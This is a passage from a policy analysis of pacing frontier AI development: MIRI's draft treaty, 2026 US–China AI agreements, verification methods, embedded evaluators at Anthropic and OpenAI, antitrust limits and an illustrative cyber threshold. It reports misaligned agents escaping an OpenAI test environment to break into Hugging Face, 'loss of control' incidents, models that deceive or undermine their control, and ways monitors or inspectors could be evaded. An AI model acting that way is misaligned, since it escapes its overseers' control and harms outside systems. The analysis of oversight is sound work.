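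Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between coordination, in which countries pursue the same goal separately, and collaboration, in which they do the work together. In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union coordinated by signing a statement of shared intentions. The American and British AI safety institutes went further and collaborated, testing OpenAI's o1 model together before its release.

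Both institutes belong to an international network of government bodies that study and test AI. In an early joint exercise, its members used testing software from Britain and Singapore. The network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name and concentrates on the science of measuring and evaluating AI. This is useful because one government can rely on another's results only if both test in comparable ways. But China isn't a member, so the network doesn't connect the two countries whose developers are furthest ahead.

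Suppose the United States and China both forbid the release of models that can break into well-defended computer systems, unless the developer has shown that its safeguards work. If one country tests for this with 20 recently discovered flaws and the other with 100 old ones, the same model could fail in one country and pass in the other. Each government might then suspect the other of going easy on its own companies. With a shared test, each could examine its own country's models and exchange the results without giving foreign inspectors access to the models.

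Cooperating on tests for dangerous AI abilities has two problems. A country could lie about its results, and a good test helps anyone trying to build the ability, because it lets them measure their progress. Bucknall and colleagues raise the second problem as a reason for caution. Governments could reduce it by agreeing on how to run the tests and keeping the most sensitive questions secret, but each would then have to trust that the other's questions were hard enough.

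Countries can share thresholds and still develop AI at different speeds. If one country's safeguards are ready in March and another's in October, each can proceed when its own are ready. The faster country keeps any advantage it gained by doing its safety work sooner, which gives its rivals a reason to do theirs faster.

### A shared limit on pace

Proposals for a global limit on the pace of AI development are several years old. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed recent proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty it describes would stop AI from becoming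 more capable until people can build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, known as FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

This is a strict limit. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing power as the ban would allow, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. People could keep using existing models, but developers couldn't train new ones on that scale.

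Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach the threshold for monitoring and about two years to reach the threshold for a ban. An unmonitored group could therefore train small models in secret, but training a large one would take years.

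Better training methods would shrink that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years of such progress, the same 16 chips could match a run of today's maximum size in about 80 days. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes frontier AI more capable or cheaper to train, with exceptions for safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

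Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. But they argue that without a ban, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those too. They expect a ban to be enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

The United States and China would lead the treaty and be the first members of its executive council, which other powerful countries could join later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want almost every country to join the treaty, and expect most to do so once the United States and China have agreed.

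Countries that stay out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Members would pressure any non-member that worked towards superintelligence, starting with diplomacy and sanctions. If that failed, they could disrupt the work. Every member would have to help with reasonable measures of this kind, or at least not obstruct them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is less demanding. It has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues consider a similar record unacceptable for superintelligence, because a single failure could kill everyone. That makes their treaty much more dangerous to enforce, since a country that never agreed to its rules might see an attack on its data centres as an act of war.

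The restrictions would end only when the world had met certain requirements, which could include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement among experts on which methods work, strong protection against misuse, and a single internationally monitored AI project. These are more specific than the "broad scientific consensus" the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for, but someone would still have to decide when they had been met. With only two countries on the council at first, either could presumably block the end of the pause if it was doing well under the restrictions.

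The plan may also be getting out of date. Scher and colleagues warn that governments need to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once one exists, they would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which requires more intrusive inspections. Less than a year after the draft appeared, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability. A treaty that limits only new training runs would now leave a good deal of risk in place, though the rating doesn't prove that Astra could cause a global catastrophe.

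Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this. They propose working towards it in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build confidence.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China have only recently begun to discuss AI at the highest level. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first discussed it at a summit in 2023, and officials met separately in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about it. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

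Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, first in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on that visit covers aircraft, beef and rare earths, but doesn't mention AI. The two leaders set up a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, this appears to leave AI and advanced chips out of the discussion.

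A more hopeful assessment from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the meeting with helping to bring AI into a more practical dialogue between the two governments. That may be true, since AI featured much more in their later meetings, but the published American results don't show it.

Xi spent three days in Washington in September. Both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

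An incident channel could still prevent a serious misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from a test in one country and got into the other's power grid, a prompt explanation might stop the second government from treating it as an attack. But the first government would have to find out what happened before it could explain it, and a delay like the week that passed before OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in would be far too long in a military crisis.

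On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use their third meeting, in Shenzhen, to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

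Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should never carry out major military actions autonomously. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that neither government included the agreement in a written statement. (SI stands for "super intelligence".)

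China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, which Rediff relays in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't confirm a specific military rule.

Even Bessent's version leaves open what counts as a "major" military action and what a human would have to do. An officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by a computer takes part in the decision but hardly controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must remain in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

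Trump also spoke about civilian rules. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", and that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails", which he didn't describe. At the same summit, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are consistent if he wants to make arrangements directly with China, without international bodies. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) mainly contrasts the two leaders' speeches.

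| Meeting | What they agreed on AI | What they only discussed or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Nothing in the American list of results | A more practical dialogue, on Fudan University's reading |
| September, Washington | A channel for AI incidents; faster work on military crisis communications | New guardrails, which Trump was reluctant to add |
| November, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent, with no written text; unspecified "joint guardrails", according to Trump | Exchange of testing practices; "moderate regulations" |
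| December, Miami (G20 summit) | Fourth meeting expected | – |

None of this slows AI development. The incident channel is for exchanging information, and the military understanding limits how armed forces use AI, not how capable it becomes. If the two countries do exchange testing practices, that will be a first step towards shared tests. Bessent also argues that America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models is to keep its own laboratories at the frontier, which is an argument against slowing down even if China would slow down too.

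### Wider forums

China and the United Nations have both tried to involve more countries. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. A permanent body with many members could spread safety standards to countries that have no AI testers of their own. It would be less suited to limiting frontier development if the United States stayed out, which seems likely given Trump's opposition to global rules.

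A United Nations advisory group recommended an independent scientific panel that would report every year on AI's capabilities, its risks and what remains uncertain. The General Assembly created such a panel in August 2025, along with an annual dialogue on AI governance. Neither can impose rules on a country, but the panel could help with the problem that Abraham and colleagues describe, in which rivals keep racing because they disagree about the danger. Governments may be more willing to accept a warning from scientists they helped to appoint than from a competitor.

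Thirty countries, including the United States and China, backed an earlier scientific report on AI safety, so countries can agree on evidence. It is much less certain that they will agree on what to do about it.

### Who would lose from slowing down

China has reason to suspect that a joint slowdown would keep it in second place. If both countries halved their speed, the capability gap would stay the same, but China would need 14 months to reach today's American level instead of the seven that Epoch AI's estimate implies.

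American officials have done little to ease this suspicion. When Bessent announced the military understanding, he also said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead." Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government had tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why the United States wants help with safety while it tries to hold China back.

An agreement can avoid this problem by setting a ceiling instead of cutting everyone's speed by the same proportion. Suppose both countries agree to stop once their models are four months of normal progress beyond today's best American model. American companies reach that ceiling in four months. Chinese companies reach it in 11 months if they keep up the same pace, and the two are level from then on.

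A ceiling favours the country that is behind, which gives the United States a reason to object. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks of their treaty. Pacing has the same drawback in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader has to wait for its rival. One possible compromise is that the United States accepts a ceiling that lets China catch up, and China accepts closer inspection in return.

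How much China would lose from an equal slowdown also depends on what it could achieve without one. If Chinese companies expect to overtake American ones soon, they would lose a lot by being held in second place. They would lose less if Bessent is right that China's own chips are "probably many years behind", because they would be unlikely to take the lead soon anyway. China may disagree with his assessment.

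### Cheating and slow agreement

A country could sign an agreement and go on developing AI in secret. How well inspectors could catch it is a technical question, but the terms of the agreement affect how much it would gain by cheating. If two countries only exchange safety research, one that cheats gains a few papers. The main advantage of building a treaty in stages, starting with agreements like this, is that each side can see how the other behaves before it has much to lose. The disadvantage is that a country that keeps a small agreement may still break a large one, where it would gain more by cheating.

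A country could also leave the agreement openly. MIRI's draft lets members keep their AI chips, so one that withdrew could quickly return to large training runs. If members dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others time to react. But people would also lose the AI services they already use. Scher and colleagues chose to let members keep the chips as a compromise, and they concede it may not be the best one.

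International agreements are often slow as well. The United States and the Soviet Union needed nine years of intermittent talks to conclude the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. If training methods become three times more efficient each year, a given amount of computing power will achieve after nine years what would have taken almost 20,000 times as much at the start. A limit on computing power set in the first year would then be useless by the last. Joint projects can be slow too. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, an international fusion project, is nine years behind schedule, while private companies are on course to overtake it.

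Small agreements between two countries can be much quicker. The American account of the May summit did not mention AI, but four months later the two governments had agreed to set up an incident channel. Scher and colleagues try to make a large agreement faster by letting a small council change the limits without asking every member. They also published their draft long before anyone was ready to sign it, so that governments would have a text to start from if a crisis changed their minds. Both ideas should help, though neither makes it easier for the United States and China to trust each other.

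### Power over AI

A treaty that can stop superintelligence has to give governments a great deal of power. MIRI's draft would have governments control large stocks of AI chips, monitor training runs, and keep track of researchers who might break the rules. The United States and China would initially lead the system that decides which countries may have AI chips. A government could use the same powers to watch its critics or keep a competitor's economy weak.

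Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but argue that the alternative is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that did what its owners wanted, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict what scientists may publish about nuclear weapons. To protect against abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control.

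This reply is most convincing to someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its owners could control it. Scher and colleagues themselves doubt that owners could control it, since their main reason for wanting a treaty is that nobody knows how to align such a system. But the risk of surveillance would begin as soon as the treaty took effect, whether or not anyone was close to superintelligence.

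Sharing research gives governments hardly any power they could abuse, and shared tests give them only a little. The risk becomes serious when governments can forbid research or deny chips to other countries. A larger council would make it harder for the two leading powers to abuse that authority, but it would also take longer to agree on changes to the limits, which might need updating every year.

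## How to combine technical measures with agreements and law

The powers an AI treaty must give governments depend partly on how they can check compliance. If nobody can tell from outside whether a company has slowed down, governments must either send in inspectors or trust the company. A regulator enforcing a national law has the same problem.

Safeguards and rules depend on each other. OpenAI had safeguards that might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but nothing obliged it to use them in its test environment. A rule that nobody can check is no better, because careful companies obey it and careless ones gain by cheating. As a rough guide,

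share of risk removed = effectiveness of the safeguard × share of developers the rule covers × share of those who comply

A safeguard that prevents 90% of incidents removes only 27% of the risk if the rule requiring it covers 60% of developers and half of them comply. Improving the safeguard to 99% raises this to about 30%, while keeping the original safeguard and achieving full compliance raises it to 54%. This calculation treats all developers as equally dangerous. Developers who break the rule are probably more dangerous than average, so the benefit of a poorly enforced rule would be smaller.

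### What inspectors can check

Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, call the science of verification "nascent" and think it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. Five methods are at different stages:

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and data centres | Who has enough computing power for a large training run | Hidden chips; what the chips are doing; methods that need fewer of them | Exporters keep some records; no international count |
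| Monitoring large training runs | Undeclared runs; dangerous abilities that appear during training | Runs disguised as other work; later changes to a finished model | Companies watch their own runs; outside review is just starting |
| Evaluators inside companies | Broken promises, weak safeguards and unreleased models | Anything they lack the time or permission to examine | Early programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI |
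| Incident reports | Failures that a company has noticed | Failures that nobody noticed or somebody hid | Legal duty in the EU and California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Protection for staff who report breaches | Deliberate cheating that employees know about | Honest mistakes; projects with very few staff | California protects some employees of frontier developers |

Chips are the easiest to count, because they are expensive and mostly sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. But in a country with a million advanced chips, inspectors who account for 98% of them miss 20,000. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the missing chips could reach 10²⁴ operations, the point at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training, in about 14 hours, and could complete a run a hundred times larger in 58 days. Counting chips is therefore a better way to enforce a high limit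 than a low one.

Monitoring a training run is harder, because the same chips can also serve customers. A data centre with 100,000 chips can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations a month. If the owner uses all of them for training and disguises a tenth of that work as customer traffic, the training hidden in one month is 26 times MIRI's limit.

Inspectors would also need to test a model at intervals during training. A rule that halts training after a failed test depends on the test being reliable, and good tests are getting harder to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for speeding up AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

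Companies can also publish measures of their own progress. OpenAI has released data on the perplexity of its models over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this release an excellent sign. Outsiders can use the data to see whether progress is speeding up, if they trust the company to report it honestly.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone who works inside a company can check much more than its published figures. In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like access".

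According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they cover.

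In a separate study that began before this arrangement, METR used such access to find that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could have argued that the pace had hardly changed. Unreleased models made the acceleration clear, so a rival without inside access might have missed it.

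The public still can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. A second evaluator could review the full evidence and say publicly whether it reaches the same conclusion.

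OpenAI's version is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations, which have quite different tasks:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for models that try to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to align or control them.
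- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes this work, which is probably the closest anyone outside has come to monitoring a frontier training run.
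- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

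Apollo also negotiated the right to explain publicly how OpenAI limits Apollo's work. A report that evaluators found no problems means little unless readers know what they were able to examine.

The size of the review team is another limit. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. How much this matters depends on whether they are looking for repeated breaches or an isolated one. If they read a random tenth of a company's records, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one breach if there are 20 separate ones, but only a 10% chance if there is just one. A small team could therefore discover that a company habitually breaks its rules and still miss the one violation that leads to a disaster. Its chances are worse if the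 company influences which records it reads.

Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine, but an evaluator without equity may still feel pressure to please the company so that it is invited back. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning evaluators from an approved list.

### Incidents and people who report them

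Regulators learn from incident reports about failures that tests didn't predict, but counting the reports can be misleading. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A company that searched its records less thoroughly might have fewer to report. If a law punishes incidents much more heavily than concealment, companies have a reason not to look for incidents.

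Employees may report what their company hides. If 500 people know about a secret training run and each has an independent 0.1% chance of reporting it, there is a 39% chance that at least one will. Legal protection that raises each person's chance to 0.5% raises the chance of at least one report to 92%. But if AI does most of the work and only 20 people know, that chance is below 10% even with the same protection. Whistleblowing could therefore become less reliable as AI takes over more research, and evaluators will need to read the records of AI agents as well as talk to staff.

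### From testing models to pacing them

In 2026, the main proposals moved from controlling the release of models to controlling the speed of development. Anthropic had previously focused on transparency laws, partly because nobody knew which specific rules would be useful. In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft.

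Under this proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if it found the risk unacceptable, with protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Private testing would depend heavily on those inspections, because developers would otherwise have a reason to hire the most lenient tester.

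The US government has restricted models even without such a law. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities. A law could at least state in advance which risks justify such restrictions.

The power to block a model's release would have done little to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face in July, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

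On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and nearly 1,400 by mid-September. The signatories, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", including technical tools and governance methods.

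The letter's signatories didn't ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. People who disagree about whether to slow down now can still agree that the world should be able to, which probably helped the letter attract so many names. Because it left open whether to slow down, the letter also didn't commit the signatories' employers to anything.

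Amodei went further in September, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. Now they can learn a great deal from existing models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet.

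His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Companies admit embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and work out how to verify them.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, but they may not have meant the same thing. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. That would do nothing about dangerous models inside companies. Leicht and Singer point out that the industry first has to agree on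 what "paced" means. It could refer to a model's abilities, how a company uses its computing power, or how it divides its resources between deploying current models and developing new ones.

Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering". Singer thinks China may change its mind if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

In his November sequel, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors without people), and pacing. The last two go beyond his June proposal because they apply to development itself. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply.

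Mowshowitz agrees with both points but worries that companies could satisfy the first two principles only on paper. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with Californian law and kept a separate policy. An auditor would need to know which of a company's documents governs its decisions and have the power to reject a weak report.

### Why companies may not be free to agree

The second step of Amodei's plan may be illegal in the United States. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. But they treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements between competitors to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles.

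An older proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, *Coordinated Pausing*, shows how the legal risk depends on the design. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses, the others stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds. The proposal has four versions:

| Version | What holds developers to it | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's view |
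|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers promise one another to pause | The agreement | High; a court may find it automatically illegal |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor | The contracts | Lower, but the result still resembles a joint restriction |
| A law requires tests and pauses | The law | Largely disappears |

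Felstead's most important point is that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, also help prove that an illegal agreement exists. Safety may not be an adequate defence. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public, because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good. A court might treat a catastrophic risk differently, but a company could spend years in court finding out and might then have to pay triple damages.

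Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is less worried. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that he thinks existing law already leaves room for cooperation on safety, and that he has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats and defences, but that statement doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop their products. Telling a rival about a new jailbreak is probably legal already, but agreeing with that rival not to start a large training run before March is much riskier.

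Amodei asked for a narrow waiver. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). Felstead opposes a general exemption and prefers a law that requires developers to stop at set capability thresholds. Such a law seems better because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another, but it depends on Congress acting in time.

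### The charge that pacing protects the leaders

The phrase "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspects that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption would keep new competitors out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public when he called for slower development. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

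Even rules made in good faith can favour large companies. A $20 million audit costs 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year, but 20% for one earning $100 million. Rules that apply only above a high threshold of computing power would exempt most small companies, but not one trying to reach the frontier.

But Amodei's interest in the outcome doesn't show that he is wrong about the danger, and pacing doesn't have to protect the leader. A shared ceiling on capability would let the companies behind catch up, while slowing every company equally would not, so the leading companies shouldn't choose the kind of limit themselves. Amodei partly agrees, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

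### Joint projects for protective AI

A limit on all frontier development slows useful AI along with dangerous AI. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a working note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes treating the two differently by giving an international project a monopoly only on certain training runs. These are runs that both exceed a set amount of computing power and aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Many other plans for an international project would give it control of all frontier development.

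AI research is on that list because automating it could speed up progress so much that a small lead becomes decisive. Companies could still train large models for other purposes. Only a few companies can afford such large training runs, so inspectors could audit each run regularly or work inside the companies. Violations could lead to a ban on further training or even prison.

Governments would also pay for AI that helps people manage the risks. Forethought's examples include systems that forecast events, analyse policies or find agreements that benefit both sides in a negotiation. Governments could fund these directly, offer grants and prizes, or make an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product if somebody builds one that meets a stated standard. Countries outside the project would share the benefits, so they would have less reason to race. Some of these systems are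 useful even when a rival has them, since both sides gain when either finds a workable treaty.

Forethought acknowledges that somebody might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one with further training. It may also be hard to define which models are prohibited. Forethought compares this to fraud, which is illegal even though no law lists every form of it. But fraud requires intent, and a model that can write good software for a bank may also be able to write software for training AI. METR thinks AI systems probably account for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A strict version of the rule might therefore cover models like those that leading companies already sell.

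The funding is easier to start than the monopoly. One government could offer a prize for a better forecasting system next year without consulting anyone, and it would lose little if other countries did nothing.

### What had happened by December 2026

| Proposal | What had been done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for pacing ("Pacing the Frontier") | Some data on the speed of progress from OpenAI and METR | An international programme to develop verification |
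| Embedded evaluators | METR at Anthropic; four organisations in OpenAI's first phase | Full employee-like access at OpenAI; a legal duty on all frontier developers |
| Coordination among companies | Endorsements from chief executives; promises in the White House Accord to discuss standards | A shared limit on pace; a clear legal basis for one |
| Global cooperation | The US–China incident channel | Shared limits and a way to check them |
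| Mandatory tests with power to block release | Restrictions on a few models, some of them under export controls | A US law that sets out the tests and the power |
| Joint projects for protective AI | None announced at the US–China summits | Money, members and an agreed list of uses |

The antitrust question was also still open. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law was enough or safety cooperation needed special protection.

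Companies moved fastest on the measure they could adopt without one another's agreement. Anthropic, which had worked with METR on earlier reviews, announced employee-like access for METR about five weeks after Amodei's essay. The steps that required commitments from competitors or governments had mostly produced statements.

### An illustration: one cyber threshold

The table illustrates, with invented figures, how the measures could work together for a model that learns to break into well-defended computer systems. No government has adopted this arrangement.

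| Part | What it requires | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Test | During training and before release, an outside evaluator gives the model 50 unpublished software flaws. The model crosses the threshold if it can use any five to break into a well-defended system. | A second evaluator gets a much higher score, or the model does things in use that it couldn't do in tests |
| Safeguard | The developer isolates the model from the internet, monitors all its actions and trains it to refuse attacks | An agent reaches an outside system |
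| Legal duty | Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer stops training it and using it internally until the regulator approves | The developer relabels the model, moves the work abroad, or pays a fine and continues |
| Foreign notification | Within three days, the government tells its treaty partners that a model has crossed the threshold and which safeguards protect it, without describing how it works | Partners find out from the press or from an attack |
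| Check | Embedded evaluators compare chip use with declared work and read the monitoring records; employees can report breaches directly to the regulator | Chip use doesn't match the declared work, or evaluators lose access |
| Condition for resuming | Monitors catch all of 60 planted violations, and two outside teams fail to break the isolation in 30 days | A similar escape happens after work resumes, or the regulator approves without seeing the results |

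If a regulator plants 60 violations and the monitors catch them all, that is good evidence that the monitors miss fewer than 5% of violations, because monitors that missed 5% would catch all 60 only about 5% of the time. To show that they miss fewer than 1%, the regulator would need to plant about 300. Neither test is much evidence of whether the monitors would catch a model that evades them in a cleverer way than the testers tried.

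Several weak checks can add up to a fairly strong one. If evaluators have a 50% chance of noticing secret work, chip records have a 30% chance of revealing it, and employees have a 40% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of these happens is 79%. This assumes that the three are independent, which they won't be if the company decides which records evaluators see and which employees they meet.

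Everything in the table except foreign notification could start under national law. A rival might learn from a notification that such a model is possible, which is a reason to keep it brief. But OpenAI announced in August that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level, so a short notice between governments need not reveal much more than that announcement did.
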